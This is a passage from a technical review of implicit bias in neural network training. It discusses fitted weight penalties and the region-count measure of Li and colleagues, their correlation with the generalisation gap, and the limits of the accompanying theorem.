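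Cross-entropy leaves a small gradient at every finite time. For a linear classifier on separable data, this gradient generally turns towards the weights as training continues. The R² of a ridge penalty then approaches 1 while its coefficient approaches zero. Here the fit correctly indicates a preference for a large l2 margin, but the coefficient does not measure the strength of that preference.

The method also returns an answer when no suitable penalty exists. For the single ReLU neuron, no function of the weights describes the bias on all datasets, but if training stops before the neuron fits its data, the regression still finds the best coefficient for that run. A linear penalty with one coefficient per weight even fits perfectly, because it can cancel any loss gradient. A good fit to one run is therefore not evidence that a general penalty exists. Stronger evidence would be a penalty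 with few coefficients that, once fitted on some datasets, predicts where training ends on others.

Such a penalty could also depend on the data, as it does for early stopping. The difficulty also arises outside neural networks. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) constructs, for each penalty in a broad class of penalties on two weights, a convex learning problem on which SGD does not follow that penalty.

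### Counting regions in input space

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, measure the function a network computes rather than a penalty on its weights, because doubling one layer of a ReLU network and halving the next changes the weight norm but not the function. They draw a line segment between two random training images, classify 200 points along it, and count the stretches with the same predicted label. A segment with predictions cat, dog, cat has three regions. A network's region count is the average over 100 such segments.

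Three convolutional architectures were trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The correlation between the region count and the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error, was 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 across all three together. For nine architectures, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. Counting regions on planes or higher-dimensional slices gave similar results.

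The relationship holds only late in training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.53 after 20 epochs and reached 0.98 only after 100. Between epochs 20 and 200, the average generalisation gap rose from 11.2 to 31.6 percentage points, while the average region count rose only from 3.14 to 3.26. Untrained networks had the lowest count, 1.13. A classifier that gives every image the same label is useless, yet it has a region count of 1 and almost no generalisation gap.

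The counts also depend on looking at thin slices of the input space. Two stretches labelled cat may be separate on the segment but connected through the rest of the space. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested 6,000 closed loops of same-label images in six ImageNet classifiers. They could fill every loop with a surface that had the same label at every point they checked. This suggests that each class may form a single region without holes. If so, counting regions in the full space would hardly distinguish one network from another.

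When Li and colleagues trained networks with larger learning rates or smaller batches, both the region count and the gap fell. The correlation between the two persisted when they changed the optimiser. But the learning rates spanned a factor of 100, and any other property that changes steadily with the learning rate would correlate with the gap too.

Data augmentation gives more specific evidence. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered the count and improved generalisation. Because it acts on the segments where the count is measured, it comes closest to changing the count directly, but it also changes the training task. Random cropping and flipping improved test accuracy by more than the change in region count would suggest, so networks with similar counts can generalise differently. None of the experiments changed the count while holding everything else fixed,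 and Li and colleagues leave using the count as a penalty to future work.

Their theorem supports only the link between learning rate and region count. It covers two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights, trained by full-batch gradient descent on the square loss. It also assumes that training reaches the edge of stability, where the largest curvature of the loss stays near 2/η for step size η. Along a segment, the network's output is piecewise linear and bends only where a neuron switches on or off. With k bends, it can change sign at most k + 1 times, which gives at most k + 2 regions. Each active neuron also adds to the curvature, so a limit on curvature limits the number of regions. The resulting bound on the average count is of order

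N / (r²η),

where N is the number of training examples and every input has length at least r.

The bound falls as the learning rate η rises, but it is loose. With 50,000 images of squared length 3,000, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of exactly 2/η, the proof gives a bound of about 670 regions, while the measured averages for ResNet-18 were around 3. The theorem does not cover batch size, deep networks or generalisation.

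Results from other measures of trained networks can also depend on the architecture or training settings. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, found that convolutional networks with smaller decision boundaries were more accurate, but the relationship was less stable in fully connected networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that changing the learning rate or the variant of SGD can reverse the trend of a common norm-based measure while barely affecting performance. They ask developers of new measures to test for this sensitivity.

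Region counts cannot reproduce the results for linear classifiers either. With two classes, a linear classifier changes its prediction at most once along a segment. So on a segment between two training examples, every linear classifier that fits the training data has a count of 1 if the labels agree and 2 if they differ. The count therefore cannot distinguish the maximum-margin direction from any other direction that separates the data.
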